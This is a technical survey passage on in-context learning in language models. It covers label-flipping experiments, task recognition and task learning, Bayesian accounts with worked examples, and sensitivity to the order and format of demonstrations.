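Some losses were much larger than the averages. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 14 points with random labels on a dataset of financial phrases, and nearly 10 points across the classification tasks when every label was wrong. For most of these models and tasks, however, ranking the demonstrations by how correct their labels are would explain little about the answer. The demonstrations helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers to choose from, and how to lay out the answer.

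### Flipped and meaningless labels

A model loses little by ignoring random labels, because they contain no rule, but flipped labels follow a consistent rule that contradicts what the words mean. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 demonstrations per class and scored the answers against the true labels. On two-class tasks, accuracy stays above 50% if the model ignores the flips and falls below 50% if it follows them.

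Size made a large difference. When all the labels were flipped, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% for text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's larger models at the time, so it mostly followed the prompt over the labels' ordinary meaning. Small models barely changed their answers. Accuracy for the GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion weights, fell only to chance.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so the models could learn what each label meant only from the pairs. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters were near chance, and only the 540-billion-parameter version did well.

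Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM better at learning the labels "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest version, but also made the models less likely to go against the meaning of real words. When every label was flipped, the accuracy of the original PaLM models fell as low as 31%, while that of the instruction-tuned models never fell below chance. This matters for chatbots, which are usually instruction-tuned.

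### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, explained such results by separating two abilities. Task recognition means working out which familiar task the prompt contains and then applying what pretraining taught about it. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from inputs to labels. Under recognition alone, the pairing carries no information:

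$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

Only the left side depends on which label belongs to which review. The right side treats the reviews and the labels as two separate collections. If a model only recognises the sentiment task, swapping the labels of "The cast is superb" and "Flat jokes and a dull plot" will not change its answer for the fifth review.

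Pan and colleagues measured the two abilities on 16 classification datasets with models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. They tested recognition with prompts that had random labels. To test learning, they removed all hints about the task from the prompt and used digits, letters or symbols as labels. They randomly reassigned these labels to classes for each prompt, because even digits have associations from pretraining ("0" tends to suggest the negative class).

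Recognition hardly depended on model size or the number of demonstrations. With only eight demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model (350 million parameters) scored about 10 points better than guessing. Learning improved with larger models and more demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with arbitrary symbols as with ordinary, correct labels. Min and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models of up to 13 billion parameters, which helps explain why correct labels seemed to matter so little.

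The largest GPT-3 model could therefore learn meaningless labels in this experiment, although flipped labels had only brought its accuracy down to chance in Wei and colleagues' tests. A model seems to learn more easily that "0" stands for praise than that "negative" does. An investigator can test a single prompt by swapping the labels between reviews. If the answer stays the same, it probably comes from the label names and pretraining. If the answer changes with the labels, the review-label pairs contributed something.

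Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning. The two abilities may also rely on different components. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that attention heads linked to recognition attend more to the demonstrated labels, while those linked to learning attend more to the query.

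### Newer tests on open models

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using up to eight demonstrations. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct classified sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 dataset with 92.5% accuracy after eight correctly labeled demonstrations and 47.4% after eight with inverted labels. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot learn inverted labels, citing a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero.

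That rate is always zero on a two-class task, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the inverted label, and no answer can match both. The model's accuracy without demonstrations was 90.4%, so it would have stayed near 90% if the model had ignored the inverted labels and fallen to about 10% if it had followed them fully. It ended up about halfway between. One inverted demonstration lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points on the sentiment tasks, and eight lowered it by more than 40. Wei and colleagues used 32 demonstrations on their two-class tasks, so eight may have been too few to show where the decline ends.

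*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) appears to contradict this. All the models it tested could learn flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding the text in the prompt. They included state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of attending back to earlier tokens. But the paper measured learning as improvement in agreement with the flipped labels as the number of demonstrations grew. By that measure, Krishna Kumar's LLaMA model learned a good deal, because its agreement with the inverted labels on SST-2 rose from about 10% without demonstrations to 52.6% with eight. The two papers may differ more in what they count as learning than in how they found models to behave.

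### The Bayesian account

If pretraining and the prompt both affect the answer, a theory should explain how they combine. Xie and colleagues proposed one in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). As the Stanford AI Lab post explains it, each document in the pretraining corpus has a hidden "concept", which covers its topic, its format and the relations between its parts. A model that predicts the next word well has to infer the concept from the text so far. Given a prompt, it does the same:

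$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} p(\text{answer} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt}), \qquad p(c \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(c)\; p(\text{prompt} \mid c).$$

The prior $p(c)$ comes from pretraining and reflects how common the concept $c$ was. The likelihood $p(\text{prompt} \mid c)$ measures how well the concept fits the prompt, including its instructions and label names.

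The sentiment task can show how this works. Suppose that pretraining has left a model with two hypotheses about prompts of this kind. One is that the labels have their ordinary meaning, with a prior of 95%, and the other is that they are inverted, with a prior of 5%. Under both hypotheses, one label in ten is a slip. A demonstration that labels "The cast is superb" as negative then has a probability of 0.9 if the labels are inverted and 0.1 if they are not, so it is nine times likelier under inversion. Each such demonstration multiplies the odds of inversion by nine. After $k$ of them, the odds are

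$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 9^k = \frac{9^k}{19}.$$

The table gives the resulting probability of inversion and the probability that the model labels "I laughed from start to finish" as negative. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a model with a prior of only 0.1%.

| Inverted demonstrations | Inversion (5% prior) | "Negative" (5% prior) | Inversion (0.1% prior) | "Negative" (0.1% prior) |
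|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 32% | 36% | 0.9% | 11% |
| 2 | 81% | 75% | 7.5% | 16% |
| 3 | 97% | 88% | 42% | 44% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 90% | 87% | 79% |

After three inverted demonstrations, the model with the 5% prior answers "negative" and the other model still answers "positive". Both models have seen the same prompt, so the difference comes entirely from pretraining. But without the demonstrations both would have answered "positive", so the prompt is a cause as well. The two contributions add when measured in log-odds of inversion, where the 5% prior contributes −2.9 and each demonstration +2.2. An explanation that lists only the demonstrations leaves out the prior's contribution, which is −2.9 for this model and −6.9 for the other.

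The same calculation explains why random labels do so little harm. If two of the four reviews have correct labels and two have inverted ones, the odds of inversion rise by a factor of nine twice and fall by the same factor twice, so the probability of inversion remains 5%. The model answers "positive", as it would have without any labels. The reviews, the label names and the format still help to identify the sentiment task. The Stanford AI Lab post explains Min and colleagues' results this way, noting that random outputs remove only one of several sources of information. The instruction-tuning results also fit if instruction tuning lowers the prior on inverted labels.

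However, the effect of adding a demonstration varies with how many are already in the prompt. The first raises the probability of inversion by 27 percentage points and the third raises it by 16, which complicates scoring demonstrations individually.

The model's own answers also need different treatment from demonstrations. A user's label is evidence about the rule the user has in mind. An answer the model generated from its current odds adds no new evidence, so an ideal Bayesian reasoner would leave those odds unchanged. If the model instead treats its own mistaken "negative" as another demonstration, the odds of inversion rise ninefold, making the next mistake more likely.

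### Evidence for and against it

Xie and colleagues proved that this kind of inference can work even though prompts look unlike ordinary documents. A list of unrelated reviews contains abrupt transitions that would be improbable in normal text, and these act as noise. As long as the evidence that distinguishes the right concept from the others outweighs the noise, the prediction becomes correct as the number of demonstrations grows. They also built GINC, a synthetic pretraining dataset with hidden concepts in its documents. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older architecture, learned in context after training on it. According to lecture slides from Princeton University, in-context learning failed on GINC when the prompt came from a concept absent from the training data.

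Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, work out how fast the right task emerges. They split the expected squared error of a model into two parts. The "Bayes gap" is the distance between the model's predictions and those of an ideal Bayesian predictor, and more pretraining reduces it. The "posterior variance" is the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor has about the task, which only more demonstrations can reduce. If the pretraining data mixes $T$ types of task, the part of this uncertainty that comes from not knowing the type is at most a constant times

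$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\, e^{-Dk/2} + (T-1)\, e^{-Ck}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the prior probability of the true type, $k$ is the number of demonstrations, and $D$ and $C$ measure how clearly each demonstration distinguishes the true type from the others. With a 5% prior, $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ is 19, the same factor as in the example. A rare task starts with a larger error, but the error falls exponentially. Wakayama and Suzuki infer that tests with few demonstrations mainly measure whether a model can identify the task, and that longer prompts measure how well it learns within that task, which resembles the split between recognition and learning.

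They checked the theory on a small transformer trained on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression problems. Its error stayed close to the ideal Bayesian predictor's, and after a few demonstrations it approached that of a predictor given the problem type. The experiments used only synthetic regression, so they do not show that a chatbot handles reviews the same way.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues found a case where the Bayesian account fails, at least in its simplest form. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), they trained transformers on linear regression tasks, each defined by a vector of ten weights with length one. Training used only vectors within a certain angle of a fixed direction. A Bayesian predictor with this training distribution as its prior gives every task outside that region a probability of zero. Bayesian updating multiplies the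 prior probability, so it stays at zero however many demonstrations the predictor sees.

When the training region extended less than about 120 degrees from the fixed direction, the transformers worked well only on tasks from that region. When it extended further, they worked about equally well on the whole sphere, including on tasks that pointed almost opposite to the fixed direction, so they had learned a more general method than their training distribution required. A Bayesian with a broader prior might behave the same way, but Goddard and colleagues leave open what that prior would be.

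*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes a less encouraging study by Hill and colleagues, in which transformers trained on least-squares regression failed when the distribution of prompts changed. The transformers' behaviour correlated with statistical patterns in the training data, which suggests memorisation. Language models also violate a basic requirement of the Bayesian account, because reordering independent demonstrations can change their answers.

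### Tracing the ability to pretraining data

If the prior comes from the pretraining corpus, the next question is which parts of the corpus produced it. Early evidence concerned word frequency. The Stanford AI Lab post describes work by Razeghi and colleagues, who tested GPT-J on arithmetic and unit conversion and counted how often each number and unit appeared in its pretraining data. Even with demonstrations in the prompt, the model did better on problems with frequent terms, including when the task was disguised by writing "3 # 4" for "3 times 4".

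Chan and colleagues studied which kinds of data produce in-context learning in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), using images of handwritten characters. Pan and colleagues summarise the helpful properties as burstiness (an item that appears once tends to appear again soon after), items with more than one possible label, and a long tail of rare classes. Natural language has all of these. A name may come up ten times in one article and never in the next thousand, so a model benefits from using the current text instead of relying on its weights.

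*Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data* (Han et al., 2023) uses gradients to find a small set of individual documents in a pretraining corpus that support in-context learning. Further training on these documents improved the ability. They were no closer in subject to the test tasks than random documents, but they contained more rare words. A model's ability to learn sentiment labels from a prompt therefore does not necessarily come from film reviews.

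*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why rare material has mixed effects. It describes pretraining as a distribution over tasks and compares light-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions. Under a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, unusual tasks are so improbable that a prompt must contain a great deal of evidence to make up for it. At a value of 5, for example, the heavy-tailed standard Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom is about 2,800 times as dense as the standard normal distribution. A heavy-tailed prior is like the 5% prior on inverted labels, and a light-tailed one like the 0.1% prior.

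Heavy tails therefore help a model identify an unfamiliar task from a prompt. They also make it harder to generalise from limited pretraining data, since extreme tasks are rare and differ greatly from one another. Azizian and Hasan found this trade-off in experiments on numerical sequences. They relate it to earlier work in which heavier tails improved in-context learning only up to a point.

These studies link the general ability to learn in context with properties of the training corpus, but they do not identify the documents that led to a particular answer, such as the texts from which a model learned to associate laughing with a favourable review.

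### Is it learning?

Researchers disagree about whether a model that mainly recognises tasks is learning. Min and colleagues' results suggested that language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt if learning means capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels in the examples. They do learn under a broader definition that also includes adapting to the kind of text, the possible answers and the format. The later results with flipped and meaningless labels show that sufficiently large models can also meet the stricter definition.

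De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, notes that in-context learning does not explicitly encode the examples it is given and relies on prior knowledge and the prompt. But De Wynter argues that it still meets the mathematical definition of learning from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which requires that a learner with enough examples will, with high probability, make few errors on new ones. This definition concerns only the examples and the errors, so a learner can meet it without changing any weights.

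Meeting the definition does not show where a model's knowledge came from. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) also used a PAC framework, and proved that a model pretrained on a mixture of hidden tasks can learn those tasks efficiently from a prompt. But they concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than about learning it.

The two are hard to separate even in principle. In the worked example, a model "learns" inverted labels by raising the probability of a hypothesis it already had. Pan and colleagues would count this as task learning if the mapping was new to the model, but they acknowledge that task learning could be an advanced form of recognition. The Stanford AI Lab post gives a harder case, in which GPT-3 learned an artificial task that labelled sports as animals and vegetables as sports. Probably no document contained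 that mapping, but pretraining may have taught the model a general operation for permuting labels that it could apply to categories it already knew.

De Wynter tried to distinguish between these possibilities with experiments that controlled for memorisation, pretraining, changes in the distribution of examples, and the phrasing of the prompt. According to a summary by DAIR.AI, the experiments covered four language models and nine formal tasks, such as recognising strings that follow a set of rules, with up to 100 examples per prompt. Accuracy rose steadily with more examples. If the models had only needed to recognise a familiar task, a few examples should have been enough, as they were in Pan and colleagues' tests with random labels.

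## Sensitivity to the order and format of demonstrations

When a prompt contains four reviews as demonstrations, reordering them can change a language model's answer. Four demonstrations have 24 possible orders and eight have 40,320, but a user normally sees the answer for only one order. The user's choice of layout, such as using the word "Sentiment:" or a blank line between reviews, can also change the answer.

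### How order enters the computation

The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so moving a review within the prompt changes which other reviews its tokens can attend to.

A toy model shows that the mask alone can make order matter. Suppose each review is a single token with the value +1 if its label is positive and −1 if it is negative, and the query is a fifth token with the value 0. Every token spreads its attention equally over itself and all earlier tokens, and the model has no other information about position. After one layer, the query holds the plain average of all five values, which doesn't depend on order. But the same layer also changed the reviews. The second now holds the average of the first two, the third holds the average of the first three, and so on. When the query averages these new values in a second layer, the review in place $j$ has a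 total weight of

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{t=j}^{5}\frac{1}{t},$$

which is 0.46 for the first review, 0.26 for the second, 0.16 for the third and 0.09 for the fourth. In the original order (positive, negative, positive, negative) the final score is +0.27, so the model answers "positive". In the reverse order the score is −0.27 and the answer is "negative". Without the mask, each review would have a weight of 0.2 in any order and the score would be 0.

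Trained attention heads do not spread their attention equally, so a real model can offset or reverse this bias towards early demonstrations. Most models also encode position explicitly. A common method rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the attention weight depends on how far apart two tokens are. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) altered the positions in pretrained models and trained small models from scratch with different encodings. They traced the order effects in their experiments to the positional encoding.

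### Order in conventional training

The order of examples can also affect conventional training. The usual objective is the sum of the losses on all examples, which does not depend on their order. But stochastic gradient descent updates the weights after each example or small batch, so the order influences the final weights. In the earlier regression example with the demonstrations $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 5)$, one pass in each order gave predictions of 3.36 and 3.30.

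If the program repeats the passes until the weight settles, the two orders give 7.30 and 7.17, on either side of the least-squares answer of 7.2. With a step size of 0.01 instead of 0.1, they give 7.21 and 7.20. The objective has a single minimum, and smaller steps bring both results closer to it. Neural networks have many minima, so training in two different orders can produce networks that differ by more than noise. Researchers usually shuffle the data at random, train several times with different random seeds, and report the average.

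During in-context learning, the model processes the demonstrations once, in whatever order the user typed them, without repeated passes to optimize an explicit objective. Some of the sensitivity to order may be appropriate, because order carries meaning in most of the text that language models learn from.

### Measurements with few demonstrations

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found that reordering the demonstrations could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. According to Sadrieh's *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), their remedy, contextual calibration, targeted three biases, including one towards labels that appear late in the prompt. It gives the model a query without content, such as "N/A", measures the model's bias towards particular answers, and corrects later predictions for it. In 2022, Lu and colleagues reported that some models performed close to the state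 of the art with the best orders and near chance with the worst. They also found that a good order for one model often did not work well for another.

Recent studies using a handful of demonstrations have measured much smaller effects of order. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of reordering demonstrations with that of replacing them, using 15 models and prompts with 8 to 28 demonstrations. For each task, they drew ten sets of demonstrations and ten random permutations, and measured accuracy on 500 test questions for all 100 combinations. They first sorted every set alphabetically (by label and then by text in classification tasks) so that the same permutation could be applied to different sets.

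Order sensitivity is the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten orders of one set of demonstrations, averaged over sets. Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten sets in one order, averaged over orders. The averages were 0.0197 for order and 0.0225 for selection, or about two percentage points each. By this measure, reordering the demonstrations changes accuracy almost as much as choosing new ones.

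The two figures overlap because each includes effects specific to one set in one order. If no order is better than another in general, and only particular combinations of set and order are good or bad, the choice of set would contribute a standard deviation of only about 1.1 points by itself, and the combination would contribute about 2. We then couldn't clearly say which demonstrations are good without specifying their order.

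Order mattered most relative to selection for GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5. Its standard deviation was 2.3 points across orders and 2.0 across sets of demonstrations, a selection-to-order ratio of 0.85. Llama 3 8B and two distilled DeepSeek models had larger standard deviations across orders, up to 3.6 points, so Li and colleagues' description of GPT-5 nano as the most order-sensitive model they tested is true only of the ratio. Li and colleagues did not test the full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model. Among the open models, larger versions were usually more stable, though Llama 3 8B was less stable than the smaller Llama models.

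They also searched for good orders by testing up to 128 permutations on a separate development set. For classification, trying 16 to 32 permutations was enough to reach over 98% of the best order's accuracy. But searching adds little when the standard deviation across orders is two points, because a typical order already comes close to the best. The best order for one set of maths problems did no better than a random order on another set.

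### More demonstrations and longer reasoning

Earlier work on prompts with hundreds of demonstrations found that order matters less as the number of demonstrations grows. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, point out that these studies mostly used classification and simple question answering. They also tested reasoning tasks, where every demonstration includes a worked solution, and tried five random orders of the same demonstrations. Performance varied little between orders on classification tasks, but on reasoning tasks the variation grew as they added demonstrations, up to 128.

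Repeating the measurement on a fresh sample of demonstrations gave less uniform results. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, across five orders of the demonstrations.

| Model and task | 16 demonstrations | 32 | 64 | 128 (number theory) or 90 (geometry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
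| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

Only Qwen2.5-14B shows steady growth. Five demonstration orders are also too few to measure a standard deviation well. If accuracy is roughly normally distributed across orders, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so most differences within a row could be due to chance.

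Chung and colleagues explain the effect of order by comparing the prompt to a curriculum. They converted each demonstration into a vector representing its content, traced the path from one vector to the next, and measured how sharply the path turned. Among random orders of 128 demonstrations, those with sharper turns tended to produce lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.55). They then built a smooth order and a jagged one from the same demonstrations, keeping similar problems close together in both. Both models they tested were more accurate with the smooth order, on number theory and on geometry.

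This experiment supports the claim that order affects performance on reasoning tasks, but not that the effect consistently grows with more demonstrations. For Qwen3-14B on number theory, the advantage of the smooth order shrank from 6.1 points with 16 demonstrations to 0.9 with 128. For GPT-5.2 on geometry, it shrank from 7.7 to 0.6, but it widened in the other two combinations of model and task. Anyone analysing a long prompt of worked solutions should not assume that order effects have averaged out, although it is uncertain whether they increase.

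### When researchers leave order out

Some attribution methods score demonstrations without regard to their order. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the same four demonstrations in several random orders and found that the standard deviation of the loss across orders was about 11% of its mean. They judged this variation minor, so they modelled only which demonstrations were in the prompt.

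This figure is not comparable with two points of accuracy, because loss can change without changing any answer. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, raising the loss by 11% lowers the probability to 89%. If it gives the correct label 50%, an 11% rise or fall in loss moves the probability to 46% or 54%, which is enough to change the answer on a two-class task. Order can therefore change the answer to a borderline query even if it has a negligible effect on the average one.

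Ignoring order seems defensible when choosing demonstrations for these tasks. The average loss on SST-2 ranged from 0.16 to 0.32 depending on which attribution method picked the four demonstrations, a much larger difference than 11%. Zhang, Duan and Zhang acknowledge that order matters more in mathematical reasoning with worked solutions. They suggest treating each order $\pi$ of a set $\mathbf{s}$ as a separate input with its own performance $F(\mathbf{s}, \pi)$, but leave this for future work.

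### Separators and templates

The word-count classifier from the first example counts only words, so adding a hash sign between the reviews would not change its predictions. A language model, however, processes the hash sign as a token like any other. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, a method that measures how much accuracy varies with superficial choices such as separators, capital letters and spacing. They found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points between prompts with the same meaning.

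Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character between demonstrations, trying 30 options such as commas, hash signs and line breaks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst characters was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. Using a larger model did not reduce the gap, which on a test of common-sense questions was 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 29.1 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

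GPT-4o had the largest gap on MMLU, 45.6 points, with 78.6% accuracy for "@" and 33.0% for "?". Most separators made far less difference than that. GPT-4o's mean accuracy across the 30 characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance.

Su and colleagues also examined attention heads in a task where the model had to look up a word among the demonstrations. With a good separator, the heads attended more to the tokens that contained the answer. Naming the separator in the instructions made models more robust and raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU by 14.2 points.

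### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

An accuracy of 33% on a test with four options is close to guessing, so some failures may have little to do with knowledge. An automatic grader has to extract an answer from the model's text, and if it finds none, it marks the response wrong.

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured this separately by placing questions from seven datasets in five templates, including plain text and JSON (a structured data format), and collecting 140,000 responses from four models. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst templates averaged 76 points for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, but only 2 points for Qwen-2.5-72B. With the JSON template, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its responses with the marks that open a code block. The grader could read only 2.8% of its responses, and its accuracy was 0.7%.

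Across all combinations of model, dataset and template, accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the share of readable responses. Part of this correlation is automatic, because an unreadable response always counts as wrong. Mehta also limited responses to 24 tokens, which may have cut some off before the answer, especially with a template that required reasoning first. His prompts had no demonstrations, so the result does not show how much of the separator effect comes from unreadable output. Still, it shows that a large drop in accuracy need not mean that the model has misunderstood the task. Some templates also improved accuracy when nearly all responses were readable, so format affected the answers themselves.

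Format still affects newer models in some conditions. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, an unreviewed preprint, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same invented facts as prose, plain lists, Markdown and tables. Recall stayed near its maximum in all formats up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, recall differed between formats, by 48 points for one model at 128,000 tokens, and no format was consistently best. Near their limits, the models mostly declined to answer instead of inventing facts. These prompts contained documents rather than demonstrations, but the results also show why researchers need to break down a drop in accuracy by type of failure before explaining it.

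The probabilities behind a response allow a similar breakdown. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 18%, "negative" 2%, and the opening of a code block 80%. Among the two valid labels it prefers "positive" nine to one, but it will probably print a code block. Chlon and colleagues separate the two parts exactly. If "positive" is correct, the loss is

$$-\ln 0.18 = -\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.2 = 0.11 + 1.61.$$

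The first term comes from choosing between the labels, and the second from giving no label. A method that attributes the total loss to demonstrations would mostly explain the second term, which concerns the answer's layout rather than the review's sentiment.

### A test of exchangeability

Order sensitivity also matters for the Bayesian account of in-context learning. A model treats observations as exchangeable if reordering them never changes their joint probability:

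$$p(Z_1, \ldots, Z_\ell) = p(Z_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, Z_{\sigma(\ell)}) \quad \text{for every permutation } \sigma.$$

By de Finetti's theorem, a model that satisfies this for sequences of any length must, under mild conditions, make the same predictions as a Bayesian with some prior over a hidden parameter. Nobody can check every order of a long sequence. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, therefore tested a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property:

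$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n}).$$

In one example, a trial of a headache drug has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A researcher can ask the model directly how the next patient will respond, or first have the model make up results for several other patients and add these to the prompt. The made-up results contain no new information, so the average prediction over many repetitions should be the same either way.

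This example shows how a Bayesian passes this test. Suppose that three of four patients recovered and that every recovery rate was equally likely beforehand. The probability that the next patient recovers is then $(3+1)/(4+2) = 2/3$. If the Bayesian makes up one more patient, that patient recovers with probability 2/3. The next prediction rises to 5/7 after a recovery and falls to 4/7 after a failure, so its average is $\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{5}{7} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{4}{7} = \frac{2}{3}$, the same as before. A model that reacted more strongly to its own made-up patients, moving to 80% after a recovery and 50% after a failure, would average 70%, so its predicted recovery rate would rise on average without data from another real patient.

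Falck and colleagues ran three experiments on synthetic data with models from the Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families. The property held when the models generated short continuations, but predictions drifted in longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not fall with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

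Failing the test rules out exchangeability, but a predictor can pass and still be sensitive to order. Suppose a predictor moves its estimate one tenth of the way towards each new outcome. If its current estimate is $p$, its average estimate after a made-up outcome is $0.9p + 0.1p = p$, so it passes. Yet it gives recent outcomes more weight. Starting from 50%, it predicts 49.5% after a recovery followed by a failure, and 50.5% after the reverse. Reordering the demonstrations in a particular prompt is a more direct way to check whether their order matters.

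Removing order sensitivity does not make a model Bayesian either. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) tests DPT, a transformer that learns from a record of past choices and rewards in its context. To make DPT insensitive to order, the researchers removed its positional encoding and causal mask and averaged its outputs over positions. The modified model still failed every martingale test.

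### Replies to the test

Chlon and colleagues accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian, and ask how much the violations cost in prediction. They measure the cost as extra log loss compared with a Bayesian predictor. If $b$ is the Bayesian prediction, $q^g$ the model's prediction with the examples in order $g$, and $\bar q$ its average over orders, then

$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q^g) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J, \qquad J \geq 0.$$

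KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the extra loss from predicting with one distribution when another is correct. The term $J$ is the part of the loss that averaging over orders would remove.

In tests, Qwen2.5 models predicted the next symbol in random sequences of zeros and ones. After 256 symbols, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. The predictions were closer to the Bayesian answer than to the plain frequency of each symbol, particularly when the models had seen few symbols.

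This is a good defence of the Bayesian account as an approximate description of predictions, at least for simple sequences, but it is less reassuring for someone explaining a single answer. Suppose the Bayesian probability is 70% and the model predicts 80% with one order of the demonstrations and 60% with another. The average prediction equals the Bayesian probability, and the effect of order adds only 0.036 bits to the average loss. Even an extra loss of 0.020 bits allows predictions of 63% and 77%. A difference of this size has little effect on the average loss but can change the answer in a borderline case.

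*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses the Bayesian account to separate sources of uncertainty, but acknowledges that the account holds only approximately in language models. To account for this, the method makes predictions less dependent on the order of demonstrations and filters out generated examples that break the Bayesian assumption.

Exchangeability is also not always the right standard. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the ideal Bayesian predictor ignores order when the examples are independent given the task, because its predictions depend on the examples only through the product of their likelihoods. The proof does not apply if someone picks each example in response to the previous ones, or if the task changes during the prompt. Suppose a user labelling twenty reviews becomes stricter halfway through. The later labels are better evidence of what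 the user wants now, so it is reasonable for a model to give them more weight.

### Testing an explanation on other orders and templates

An explanation based on one prompt can fail to separate the effect of a demonstration's content from the effect of its position. In the toy model at the start of this section, each review's weight in the final score is an exact explanation.

| Review | Weight in the original order | Weight in the reverse order | Average over all 24 orders |
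|---|---|---|---|
| The cast is superb | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Flat jokes and a dull plot | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Warm, funny and well paced | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Two hours of my life wasted | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

An investigator who tested only the original order would conclude that "The cast is superb" matters five times as much as "Two hours of my life wasted". Across all orders they matter equally, so the difference comes entirely from their positions. The same problem can affect any result based on a single prompt, including a finding that an attention head is essential or that a vector represents the task.

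Testing every order is unnecessary and rarely feasible. Four rotations of the list put each review in each place once, and would give the correct average in this example. Rotations mostly keep the same neighbours together, so it helps to test random orders too. Twenty random orders would put the standard deviation between about 0.76 and 1.46 times the estimate, a much narrower range than five would give. Measuring leave-one-out effects for eight demonstrations takes nine forward passes, so doing this for every combination of 20 orders and five templates would take 900.

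For each query, researchers running such a test would first report how often the answer stayed the same across orders and across templates, and how much probability the model gave to the valid answers. They should count prompts that led to unreadable responses separately. They would then report each demonstration's average score, how widely the score varied, how much of that variation its position in the prompt explains, and how often the same demonstration ranked first. For a claim about an attention head, the equivalent of these scores is the effect of disabling the head in each order and template.

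These results have to be specific to the query, because an average over a dataset can hide large effects on individual queries. If each order made the answers to 50 of 500 test questions right or wrong by independent coin flips, overall accuracy would vary with a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points. Sadrieh found the same problem with templates in four models. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the template and the example, and a single template was rarely the best or worst for every example.

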